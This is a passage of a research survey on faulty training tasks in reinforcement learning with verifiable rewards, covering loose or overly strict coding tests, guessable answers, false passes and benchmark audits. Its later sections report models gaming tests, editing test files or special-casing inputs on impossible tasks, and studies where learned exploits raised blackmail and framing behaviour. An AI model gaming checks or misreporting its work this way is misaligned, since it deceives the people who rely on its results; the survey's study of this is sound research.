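### Repairing the statement

Some tasks that a filter would discard need only one more sentence to be solvable. In one Moto task, the issue reports that removing a nonexistent permission raises no error, although Amazon's own service raises one. The hidden test also checks the text of the error message, which the issue does not give. The base model failed all eight attempts, but it passed seven of eight after Zhang and colleagues added a requirement giving the message.

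The 154 repaired tasks that were measured before and after repair gained an average of 2.1 passes out of eight. The average did not change on 92 unchanged tasks that the researchers measured again, so the gain was not just sampling noise. Some of the gain may have come from hints in the added text. For example, in a DVC task that also went from zero to seven passes, the repair had to name the function that the test calls, which told the agent where to make the fix.

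To limit such help, repairs could not contain file paths, private names or the solution, and two models checked each one for leaks. Each repaired task then went through the audit again. Of the 588 tasks the team tried to repair, 184 passed every check. The team did not try to repair another 471 because no change to the statement could help. Both auditing models reached this judgment for 310 of them, and nearly all the others had a test that depended on the program's internals, such as a private name.

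Only 42 of the 512 tasks in the audited training set had a repaired statement, so the training result mostly reflects the removal and replacement of flawed tasks. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether repairing flawed tasks works better than removing them.

The whole audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use. A cheaper version that relies on a model's first reading of each task may be possible. GPT-6.1 Sol's first reading matched the final verdict on 95% of tasks and Claude's on 91%, before anyone had run an alternative fix. Nobody has yet tested whether training on tasks chosen this way gives the same benefit.

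### Adding tests against wrong patches

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce false positives. They turned the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests for 143 tasks in the audited set, then trained on the set with these tests added. The new tests caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches from training. About half of the false positives in the sample were on tasks with no new tests.

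The average reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower than before. Stricter tests would lower it even if the model's behavior had not changed, so Zhang and colleagues applied them to patches from two runs that had trained without them. The reward on those patches fell by 13.2 and 14.5 points. Training with the stricter tests had therefore raised the model's pass rate on them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points compared with those two runs.

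Benchmark scores did not change detectably either. They were 0.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, both well within the variation between runs. These benchmarks could have missed an improvement, because their tests also accept some wrong patches. Studies of small models trained on weak tests give more direct evidence of the effect on learning.

### Arctic-SWE

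*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reached similar conclusions about auditing and a more positive one about stronger tests. It examined 17,861 tasks from three other collections, all of which had passed the usual check with the gold patch. An agent based on the 27B model Qwen3.8 wrote plausible but wrong patches and correct but unusual ones, and scored both with the tests used in training.

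The tests were too loose on 30.0% of the tasks and too restrictive on 17.6%. One task from Pillow, an image library, is to make a function invert black-and-white images instead of raising an error. Its test calls the function and ignores the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged received full reward. The test for a task from a Microsoft Azure tool is too restrictive. The task is to fix a help message that omits an option, but a patch that added the option to the printed message failed because the test required the function to return the message as text.

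Liu and colleagues kept 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 whose issues they had rewritten to state what the tests require. They did not rewrite an issue when a test required the gold patch's implementation, because rewriting it would have changed the task from fixing a bug to reproducing one particular program.

A 4B model trained on the 7,500 tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained on a comparison set of equal size, at all five comparison points. The agent had rejected nearly all the tasks in the comparison set, so the gain over an ordinary unaudited collection would probably be smaller.

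In another comparison, Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests of 4,889 tasks with loose tests. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% after 200 steps, while the one trained on the same tasks with the old tests scored no higher than 55.5% in 350 steps. This result may differ from the null result above because every task here had loose tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues added tests to only about a quarter of theirs. But most of the comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* used a single run per setting.

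*Arctic-SWE* also tests a pass-rate filter during training, which retires a task after three consecutive groups in which all eight rollouts fail. Over matched checkpoints, the model averaged 53.2% with the filter and 53.9% without it, a difference within the noise. Both runs excluded all-fail groups from the updates, so the filter could save rollouts but do little else.

### Faulty tasks in the benchmarks

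The same faults turned up in benchmarks that developers had already tried to clean. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had material faults. Tests on 35.5% enforced specific implementation details, and tests on 18.8% checked features that the task statement did not mention. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, the rate for the whole benchmark may be lower.

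OpenAI also found that models could pass some of these tasks from memory. One task requires a new parameter, edit_only, that the problem statement does not ask for. GPT-5.2 added it after recalling from Django's release notes that it had appeared in version 4.1. This supports the suspicion that models can pass tasks like the pandas one from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. Some have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass, and looking for tasks with low pass rates would not reveal this fault.

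*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired 391 of the tasks and removed 89. Zhang and colleagues used this version for their comparison. Many of the changes to task statements added a short detail that the tests already enforced, such as an exact value or name. When a repair addressed a flagged fault, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the revised task from its text. The best agent solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

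## Kimi k1.5 and PACE: hard problems with guessable answers

A wrong patch can pass a coding task when the tests don't catch its bug. In mathematics and science, the verifier usually has even less evidence because it checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound solution.

### Kimi k1.5's guess test

The Chinese company Moonshot AI presented its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in January 2025. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes two measurements for choosing training items. The first estimates difficulty. A version of the model that had so far learned only from example answers attempted each item ten times, and the team used its pass rates to remove most of the trivial items.

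The second measurement identifies problems whose answers are easy to guess. The team had noticed that some complex problems have simple answers, so a model can earn the reward with incorrect reasoning. It dropped all multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. For general question-answering items, it told a model to guess each answer eight times without writing out any reasoning, and deleted the item if any guess was right. The team reports that eight guesses remove most easily exploited items, but it gives no figures and does not compare training with and without the test.

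Kimi k1.5 describes no rule for dropping never-solved items, and its training method would give them extra weight. It samples items in proportion to 1 minus their success rate, so an item the model never solves comes up twice as often as one it solves half the time. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO does, so a group of only wrong answers would normally have almost no effect. But after an initial phase, training adds a length reward, which subtracts up to half a point (before weighting) from long wrong answers and nothing from short ones. An unsolvable item would then train the model to give shorter wrong answers.

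### Why a difficulty filter keeps guessable items

Suppose a five-option chemistry question has a wrong answer key and is too hard for the model, which picks an option at random. The question's pass rate is 0.2, so ten samples will include two passes on average, and the question will look hard but learnable. By the formula for dynamic sampling, a group of 16 rollouts on this question has mixed rewards about 97% of the time, compared with 28% for a valid problem that the model solves 2% of the time.

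The filter therefore keeps the impossible chemistry question in nearly every draw and drops the valid problem in most of them. A stricter threshold, such as a minimum pass rate of 10%, would make this worse, because the filter would almost always drop the valid problem and still usually keep the impossible one.

A model that gets the chemistry right would never match the wrong key, so the filter would drop the question. Wrong keys therefore survive mainly on questions that the model can't answer, or on which it makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the key. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) uses the term "rollout feasibility" for this condition, in which training can reinforce a wrong reference answer only if the model can produce that answer in a rollout.

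### What the guess test removes

With eight random guesses, the guess test would flag the chemistry question 83% of the time. So the test can catch unsolvable items that a pass-rate filter keeps, although Kimi's developers designed it for sound problems with guessable answers.

This filter also deletes good problems. A counting problem whose answer is 2, for example, may be a good exercise even if a model can guess the answer. If the model guesses correctly 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight guesses is right is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The team would then delete the problem, even if the model needed careful reasoning to solve it reliably.

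The test also misses many answers that the model guesses correctly only occasionally. The table compares eight guesses with the 160 rollouts that an item receives over ten passes through the dataset, at 16 rollouts per pass. It assumes that the model guesses equally well in both settings.

| Chance that one guess is right | Deleted by the guess test | Guessed at least once in 160 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
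| 0.5% | 4% | 55% |
| 1% | 8% | 80% |
| 2% | 15% | 96% |
| 5% | 34% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 57% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 83% | Over 99% |

If a guess matches a wrong reference answer once in 50 tries, dynamic sampling will rarely keep the item out of training for a whole run, and the guess test will usually fail to remove it too.

*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* still uses the test. Small models made eight attempts at each problem without thinking first, and the paper removes every problem that one of them got right. It also removes problems containing words such as "How" or "Explain", because their answers may be hard to check. Taken literally, that rule deletes "How many prime numbers are below 30?", which has a short and easily checked answer.

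*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied a milder version to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. This version removes a problem if a model's direct answers match the key at a low but non-zero rate, for example under 5%. Problems with higher rates stay in, on the grounds that they are probably just easy. The rule would also keep the five-option question with the wrong key, since a random guess matches that key 20% of the time.

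The same paper shows that a rare pass isn't always a guess. People read every solution that reached the right answer to the hardest problems left after the filter, which the models solved in fewer than one attempt in 20. The untrained model had solved seven of these problems at least once. One case was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the count was four of six. But one sound solution among many attempts doesn't show that most of the passes were sound.

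### Are multiple-choice questions worth keeping?

Excluding every multiple-choice question is a blunt rule, and there is some evidence that it gives up useful data. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, studied how the wrong options affect training. They write the chance that a model picks the correct option after flawed reasoning as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is the tendency to favour the correct option for some other reason, such as the rest being obviously wrong. Adding options reduces only the second term. Making the wrong options more tempting reduces the first.

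Giving questions more options and making the wrong options more tempting both helped keep flawed reasoning from earning rewards. With two options per question, 24.1% of annotated responses reached the correct option through flawed reasoning, compared with 9.5% with ten options. On medical questions, replacing weak wrong options with more tempting ones lowered the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%. In each case, a model made the first judgement and people then checked it.

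Guo and colleagues also cut a set of ten-option questions down to two options and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them with GRPO. The model scored 49.4% on ten-option test questions when the remaining wrong option was the one it was least likely to choose, and 53.2% when it was the one it was most likely to choose. Training with all ten options gave 58.6%. With the least likely wrong option, the model soon answered many questions correctly in every rollout and its responses became shorter, as would be expected if it were learning to eliminate the implausible option instead of working out the answer.

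The usual alternative is to remove the options and ask for the answer directly, as Mistral did for Magistral. Guo and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with medical questions. For Qwen2-7B, none beat training on the original questions, which gave an average score of 40.9% over five medical tests. For Llama, all three beat it by 1 to 1.5 points. Keeping the multiple-choice format but using better wrong options gave the highest averages, 42.6% for Qwen2-7B and 51.9% for Llama. But four of the five tests were multiple-choice, which favours a method that keeps the options.

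Writing new options can also create faulty items. For 222 of 5,000 questions, the generator at some point proposed a "wrong" option that was another name for the correct answer, such as thiamine for vitamin B1. A check for equivalent meanings caught these cases; without it, the verifier would have rejected a correct choice.

None of this fixes a question whose answer key is wrong. More tempting options make a random guess less likely to match the key, but a model that matches it is still rewarded for a wrong answer.

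### PACE: how many passes are false

The guess test asks whether a problem can pass without reasoning. A developer also needs to know how often the passes on a hard problem are false. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive an answer from Bayes' theorem. Let a be the true success rate, the chance that an attempt is really correct, and let e be the chance that the verifier accepts an incorrect attempt. If the verifier always accepts correct attempts, then

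pass rate = a + (1 − a)e

share of passes that are false = (1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

If e = 0.02 and the model really solves a problem 1% of the time, then 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct and pass. The verifier also accepts 2% of the other 9,900, or 198. So 198 of the 298 passes, about 66%, are false. The table gives other values for the same e.

| True success rate | Pass rate the developer sees | Share of passes that are false |
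|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2% |
| 10% | 12% | 15% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 49% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 66% |
| 0 (unsolvable) | 2.0% | 100% |

The last two rows show that pass rates provide little information about the hardest items. One problem is valid and the other is impossible, yet their pass rates differ by a single percentage point, so telling them apart would take thousands of rollouts.

The formula uses the same e for every problem. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since wrong reasoning reaches the right answer to a multiple-choice question far more often than to an open one. Kimi's guess test could provide a rough estimate of e for each problem. Suppose a model guesses correctly 10% of the time on each of two problems. With reasoning, it passes the first 60% of the time and the second 12%. If wrong reasoning succeeds about as often as a blind guess, then 7% of the passes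 on the first problem are false, compared with 81% on the second. Kimi's rule would treat both problems alike, while a rule that compared each problem's pass rate with its guess rate would keep the first and drop the second.

#### Sampling until something passes

Some developers keep sampling a hard problem until it yields a pass. Rao and colleagues argue that this brings in more and more false passes. They consider problems that first pass on attempt N and prove that the expected share of false passes rises with N. If every true success rate is equally likely beforehand, their expression simplifies to

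Ne / (1 + Ne)

With e = 0.02, the share is 4% for a problem that passes on the second attempt, 24% on the 16th and 67% on the 100th. The share rises because a problem that passes later is more likely to be one that the model cannot solve, not because the verifier gets worse.

They tested the prediction with Qwen3-8B, which answered each problem up to eight times. Three people with doctorates in mathematics judged 300 accepted responses, 100 from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a response came from.

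| Attempts needed for both a pass and a failure | False according to experts | According to a 32B judge model | According to a 72B judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3 or 4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 to 8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

The rise from 28% to 49% is well beyond chance for samples of this size, although 28% and 35% are not clearly different. These figures imply an e much higher than 0.02. Setting e to 0.15 gives 23% at two attempts, 31 to 38% at three or four, and 43 to 55% at five to eight, close to the experts' figures. Under the judge models' instructions, a correct answer fails if it lacks a reliable derivation. If the experts used a similar standard, an e of this size is plausible.

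About half of the passes in the last group were therefore false. A filter with four samples would drop the problems in this group, and a filter with eight would keep them. The judge models found no more than half of the false passes that the experts found, so a developer who screened solutions with one of these models would miss at least half of the false passes.

One such pass was on a problem that asks for the integer part a and the decimal part b of √2, and for 1/b. A Llama model calculates 1/b as about 2.42, produces strings of unrelated words, and then gives the final answer 2.414, which was accepted. The reference answer is √2 + 1, or about 2.414, though it omits the value of a, which the problem also asks for.

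#### The effect on training

Rao and colleagues trained their models with direct preference optimization (DPO). Unlike GRPO, DPO uses pairs of responses to the same problem, one accepted and one rejected, and trains the model to prefer the accepted one. The researchers varied the number of attempts used to find each pair. The table shows average scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Attempts per problem | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
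|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 4 | 21.1 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 20.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| PACE | 22.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

Llama scored a point lower with 16 attempts than with two, Qwen3-8B scored about the same, and Qwen3-4B scored a point higher. For Llama, 16 attempts produced three times as many training pairs and took five times as long. More sampling therefore brought little or no gain for the extra time, but the results don't show that the extra false passes did harm. With 5,000 pairs in every setting, Llama scored 21.3 or 21.4 at each number of attempts.

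The paper's own method, PACE, stops after two attempts. If both fail, the model receives one of its failed attempts together with the reference answer and must write a corrected solution. A program then removes the final answer from that solution and has the model finish it again. PACE uses the corrected solution only if the model reaches the reference answer again. PACE matched or nearly matched the best of the other settings, with about a fifth of the compute needed for 16 attempts.

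In a further experiment, Rao and colleagues made 20% of the problems unsolvable by replacing their reference answers with "0". Llama matched 4.3% of these false answers at least once with two attempts, and 28.1% with 16. These rates are consistent with Llama answering 0 in about one attempt out of 50, whatever the problem. A filter that dropped problems never solved in 16 attempts would therefore have kept more than a quarter of the unsolvable ones. PACE matched 4.9%, even though it shows the model the false answer, because the check rejected most solutions that did not lead to that answer.

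However, matching fewer false answers did not keep the model accurate. After four rounds of training on the corrupted data, accuracy was 12.7% with two attempts and 19.1% with 16, compared with 20.4% for PACE. Rao and colleagues attribute the collapse at two attempts to a shortage of training pairs.

They ran only a small check with GRPO, using a 0.6B model and 7,500 problems. Groups of two, four, eight and 16 rollouts gave average scores of 33.4, 32.6, 34.8 and 34.3. These scores show no sign that larger groups hurt performance under GRPO, but the test is too small to rule it out.

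### What a lucky pass teaches

A quarter or more of the passes on some problems may rest on bad reasoning, but reinforcement learning on final answers can still improve a model's reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) confirms that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning before such training. After training, the reasoning behind correct answers was much more reliable on several mathematics benchmarks, though not on one called Minerva. An 8B model judged the reasoning in each solution several times.

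The way GRPO computes advantages may explain why. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, four contain sound reasoning and pass. The other 12 contain flawed reasoning, but two of them pass by luck. Each pass gets an advantage of about 1.29 and each failure about −0.77, so the flawed rollouts average −0.43. Training therefore makes flawed reasoning less likely overall, even though it reinforces the two lucky rollouts.

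This protection requires that some rollouts reason soundly and that the reference answer is right. If all 16 rollouts are flawed and one passes by luck, their advantages average zero, and the update favours whatever the lucky rollout did. If the reference answer is wrong, and the four sound rollouts fail while two of the 12 flawed ones match it, each sound rollout gets an advantage of −0.38 and the flawed ones average 0.13, so the update favours flawed reasoning.

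Experiments with wrong reference answers show that a pass-rate filter can easily miss such items. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model on problems whose reference answers were all wrong and came from the model's own earlier mistakes. Its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data because it already tended to make those mistakes, but its accuracy fell and its reasoning became shorter. Any filter that selects for a healthy pass rate would be more likely to keep these items than sound ones.

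The damage may be small when most of the data is sound. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced some reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. When they replaced up to 30% of the answers, test performance stayed close to that of training on clean data in most of the seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced. In mathematics, by contrast, the training reward for Llama was nearly the same at every level of corruption. Llama therefore learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones, and a developer could not have detected the corruption by watching the reward.

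### Hard problems that pass but never improve

A false pass can also be useless without being harmful. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, looked for problems that earn rewards during training without the model improving on them. They used GRPO with dynamic sampling and began with problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if it received at least one reward during training but the final model still solved it in fewer than 10% of 32 attempts. To reduce noise, they counted only problems that met this definition in all three training runs.

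| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No reward in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14% | 17% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 32% | 22% | 38% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems, and they do not add up to 100 because some problems fell into different classes in different runs. Roughly half of the hard problems that earned rewards and were classified consistently were unlearnable. A filter that removes never-solved problems keeps them, and they take up places in the batch whenever a rollout passes.

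The model often reached correct answers to these problems through poor reasoning. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the reasoning behind the 0.5B model's correct answers from 0 to 5. Unlearnable problems had lower ratings than learned ones at the start, and the gap widened during training. In one example, the task is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The model describes the region as a flat square and gives it corners with negative coordinates. It then calculates an area of 256 and multiplies it by one eighth for no good reason, which gives the correct volume of 32.

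Chen and colleagues tried three ways of giving the model more correct solutions to the unlearnable problems, but its performance on them barely improved. They fixed the mix at one correct rollout in every group of eight, reusing earlier correct rollouts where necessary. In separate experiments, they trained on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64, and had the small model imitate correct solutions from a 7B model. The model quickly learned easier subproblems, but this made little difference on the original problems. In some longer runs, the reward on unlearnable problems jumped, but accuracy on other problems fell at the same time, which looks like memorisation.

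They attribute this to the model representing these problems badly. For each problem, they calculated the direction in which its correct rollouts would move the weights. The directions for the unlearnable problems had little in common with those for the other problems, or even with those for newly written problems that required the same method. Training a 3B model further before reinforcement learning made these directions more alike, which suggests that the weakness comes from what the model learned earlier.

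If a problem's reference answer is wrong but the model occasionally guesses it, the results would look much the same, with a few rewards, weak reasoning and no progress. The training curve alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the reference answer is wrong or the problem is valid but the model is not ready for it. The models were also small, and the ratings of the reasoning come mainly from the smallest. A stronger model might learn many of the same problems.

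### Right answers by wrong methods

Larger models also take shortcuts on hard questions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems for solution hacking, their term for reaching the correct answer by guessing, searching or recalling a formula at the step where the problem calls for a derivation. They labelled 300 solutions with experts' help and used them to calibrate a panel of three judge models. Eleven models then produced 3,528 solutions to competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark written by specialists.

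The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. These rates include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. Among correct answers, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest model in the comparison. The increase with difficulty agrees with the formula for false passes. Under that formula, the less often a model can solve a problem properly, the larger the share of its correct answers that it reaches by other means.

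Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. If those error rates held everywhere, the panel would overestimate the share of shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%. The rates for individual models are therefore better read as estimates that could be too high or too low.

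The definition also covers more than guessing. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended reasoning with a search. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves that the answer is right, and a developer might be happy to reward the solution.

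They also tested an instruction that forbade shortcuts and let the model decline to answer. Across three strong models, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, though the instruction also made the models give up on some problems they could have solved.

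These measurements concern finished models, so they do not show whether training on guessable problems caused the behaviour. Successive versions of OpenAI's and Google's models took fewer shortcuts, while Anthropic's Claude Opus improved over three versions and then got worse in the fourth. These trends are hard to reconcile with the claim that more reinforcement learning always produces more guessing.

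The form of the answer seems to matter as well as the difficulty. The flagged share was 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark that is also very hard. Ren and colleagues suggest that an integer or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a symbolic formula, though they treat this as a pattern and not an established cause. The DAPO team rewrote its problems so that every answer was an integer, which makes the verifier less likely to reject a correct answer but, if Ren and colleagues are right, may also make it easier for a model to guess one.

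## ImpossibleBench: unsolvable tasks that only a shortcut can pass

Deciding whether a right answer came from sound reasoning takes experts or imperfect judge models. Researchers can measure shortcuts more cleanly in coding, where they can build tasks that no honest attempt can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the task statement. A program can then pass only by violating the statement, so the pass rate equals the rate at which a model takes shortcuts.

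### Building an impossible task

Each task has two versions. Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the primes below n, and a test checks that it returns 10 when n is 30. The "one-off" version changes the expected value to 11. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one that checks for 11, so the two tests contradict each other and the second also contradicts the task statement.

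Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes for 103 programming-contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the changed tests on the original developers' fix and on an empty patch, and discarded any that either one passed. This check can't detect a broken test file. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) later excluded 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the changed test file was broken (for example, it did not compile). A model that leaves the tests alone cannot pass such a task even with a shortcut, so the original pass rates may be somewhat low.

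The models could read and edit the tests, but were instructed to leave them unchanged, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the statement. In 2025, GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some passes came from edited tests, and others from code that treated the tested input as a special case.

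These rates depended heavily on the setting. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 took a shortcut 92% of the time when told to pass all the tests, and 1% of the time under the strict instructions above. The strict instructions lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Models also took shortcuts more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because even a shortcut may require some understanding of the code.

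Hiding the tests reduced the shortcut rate almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. SWE-Gym also hides its tests from the agent, which may help explain why its never-solved flawed tasks rarely produced a pass during training.

### Shortcut rates in 2026

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar test on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the task statement and one that contradicted it. Each model made 120 attempts. An attempt counted as a shortcut if it edited the test file or its program passed the contradictory test.

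| Model | Shortcut rate | Shortcut attempts that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | None taken |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | None taken |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 of 120 |

Ozer and Nti's instructions were less clear than those in *ImpossibleBench*. They told the model to follow the statement, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Some of the models may have been trying to reconcile these two demands, and Kimi K3 usually disclosed what it had done. When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the statement takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models took a shortcut in 280 attempts.

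The two Claude models reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 attempts. The other models nearly always noticed it too. Two judge models found that the reasoning in 97% of the shortcut attempts showed awareness of the conflict. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek together, the shortcut rate rose from 68% to 86% when the models were told that they had already failed repeatedly.

This matters for filtering because a verifier that checks only the tests rewards a shortcut equally whether the model explains or conceals it.

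### The life cycle of a gamed item

Suppose a training set includes an impossible task, and the model takes a shortcut in a share h of its rollouts. All the other rollouts fail, even those that follow the statement perfectly. The pass rate is therefore h, and by the formula for dynamic sampling, the chance that the filter keeps a group of eight is

1 − h⁸ − (1 − h)⁸

The table adds the advantages that GRPO would assign in the most likely kind of mixed group.

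| Shortcut rate h | Group kept | Most likely mixed group | Advantage of a shortcut | Advantage of an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | None | | |
| 1% | 8% | 1 pass in 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 10% | 57% | 1 pass in 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 50% | 99% | 4 passes in 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 34% | 7 passes in 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 100% | 0% | None | | |

These figures are derived, not measured in an experiment. They imply that the filter drops the task before the model starts using the shortcut, keeps it while the model is learning the shortcut, and drops it again once the model uses the shortcut consistently. In the training logs, this last stage looks the same as a model mastering an ordinary task.

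The filter does not prevent harm at any of these stages, because the unanimous groups it drops would not have changed the model. It replaces them with mixed groups, some of which may come from other impossible tasks. For example, suppose 5% of the groups drawn come from impossible tasks with a shortcut rate of 30%, and 30% of the ordinary groups are mixed. About 14% of the groups that remain after filtering then come from impossible tasks.

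The formula also suggests that an established habit of taking shortcuts would be hard to unlearn. If training on other tasks lowered h from 100% to 95%, the impossible task would start to appear in the batch again. A typical mixed group would have seven shortcuts and one honest attempt, and the update would penalise the honest attempt heavily.

The same shortcut may work on many real tasks, so they do not go through this cycle independently. If a training set has 100 impossible tasks and the model takes the shortcut once in 1,000 rollouts, each task has less than a 1% chance of a pass in a group of eight rollouts. But there is a 55% chance that at least one of the 100 tasks has a pass, and rewarding that pass can make the shortcut more likely on the other 99.

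#### When a one-time filter protects better

A one-time offline filter removes tasks permanently, which is an advantage with impossible tasks but not with hard valid problems. If the starting model rarely exploits the tests, the filter removes impossible tasks before the model learns a shortcut. With 16 samples per task, it removes 85% of the tasks that have a shortcut rate of 1%. Dynamic sampling leaves all of these tasks in the pool. *Arctic-SWE*'s rule of retiring tasks that keep failing would also remove most of them early in training. *Kimi-Dev*'s practice of bringing back tasks that the model has begun to solve would undo this protection, because a model that begins to pass an impossible task must be exploiting the tests.

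The protection depends on the starting model. At the average rates Ozer and Nti measured, dynamic sampling with groups of eight would drop every impossible task for the two Claude models, which never took a shortcut, and for Gemini, which always did. It would keep about 70% of the groups for GPT-5.6 Sol and at least 95% for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. These percentages are upper limits because the shortcut rate varies between tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol always took the shortcut on some tasks and never on the others, the filter would drop all of its groups.

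### Training on altered tests

No published experiment appears to compare training on impossible tasks with and without a pass-rate filter. The closest evidence comes from *Shallow Beliefs*, in which Jose and Stastny (2026) studied a different question. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 LiveCodeBench problems whose tests they had made incorrect. The prompt described two working exploits, so the model did not have to discover them.

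Some runs never learned to use the exploits, but in those that did, the shortcut rate reached about 100% within 24 training steps. Jose and Stastny note that the model then stops updating, and conclude that each run gets roughly the same amount of training on shortcuts, however early it learns them. This halt in updates matches the last stage of the life cycle, although GRPO produces it without a filter.

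They also tested whether the training changed behaviour elsewhere, such as whether the model would blackmail someone or frame a colleague in a simulated workplace. In runs that learned the exploits, misaligned behaviour increased as the shortcut rate rose. The increase was largest in a model that had first trained on synthetic documents presenting such exploits as acceptable. Its average misalignment score, excluding one test that the documents alone strongly affected, rose from 0.298 to 0.432. Training in a patched environment, where the exploits did not work, raised the score only to 0.334. In a model not trained on the documents, learning the exploits raised the score from 0.265 to 0.298.

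#### Exploits that the model must find itself

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, without hints, on a varied collection of coding tasks with exploitable tests. Such tasks need not be impossible, unlike those in *ImpossibleBench*, so an honest solution may also pass.

Both models found exploits fairly easily. The researchers had designed one set of tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. But on a set of bug-fixing tasks, Kimi never found an exploit. Whether an exploitable task changes the model therefore depends partly on what the model happens to try.

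The trained models also took shortcuts more often on tests they had not trained on, including *ImpossibleBench* and a chess task. But they often tried only one exploit before stopping, even where another would have worked. Unlike Jose and Stastny, Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no broader misalignment. They suggest that their models learned a collection of techniques and only a weak general tendency to use them.

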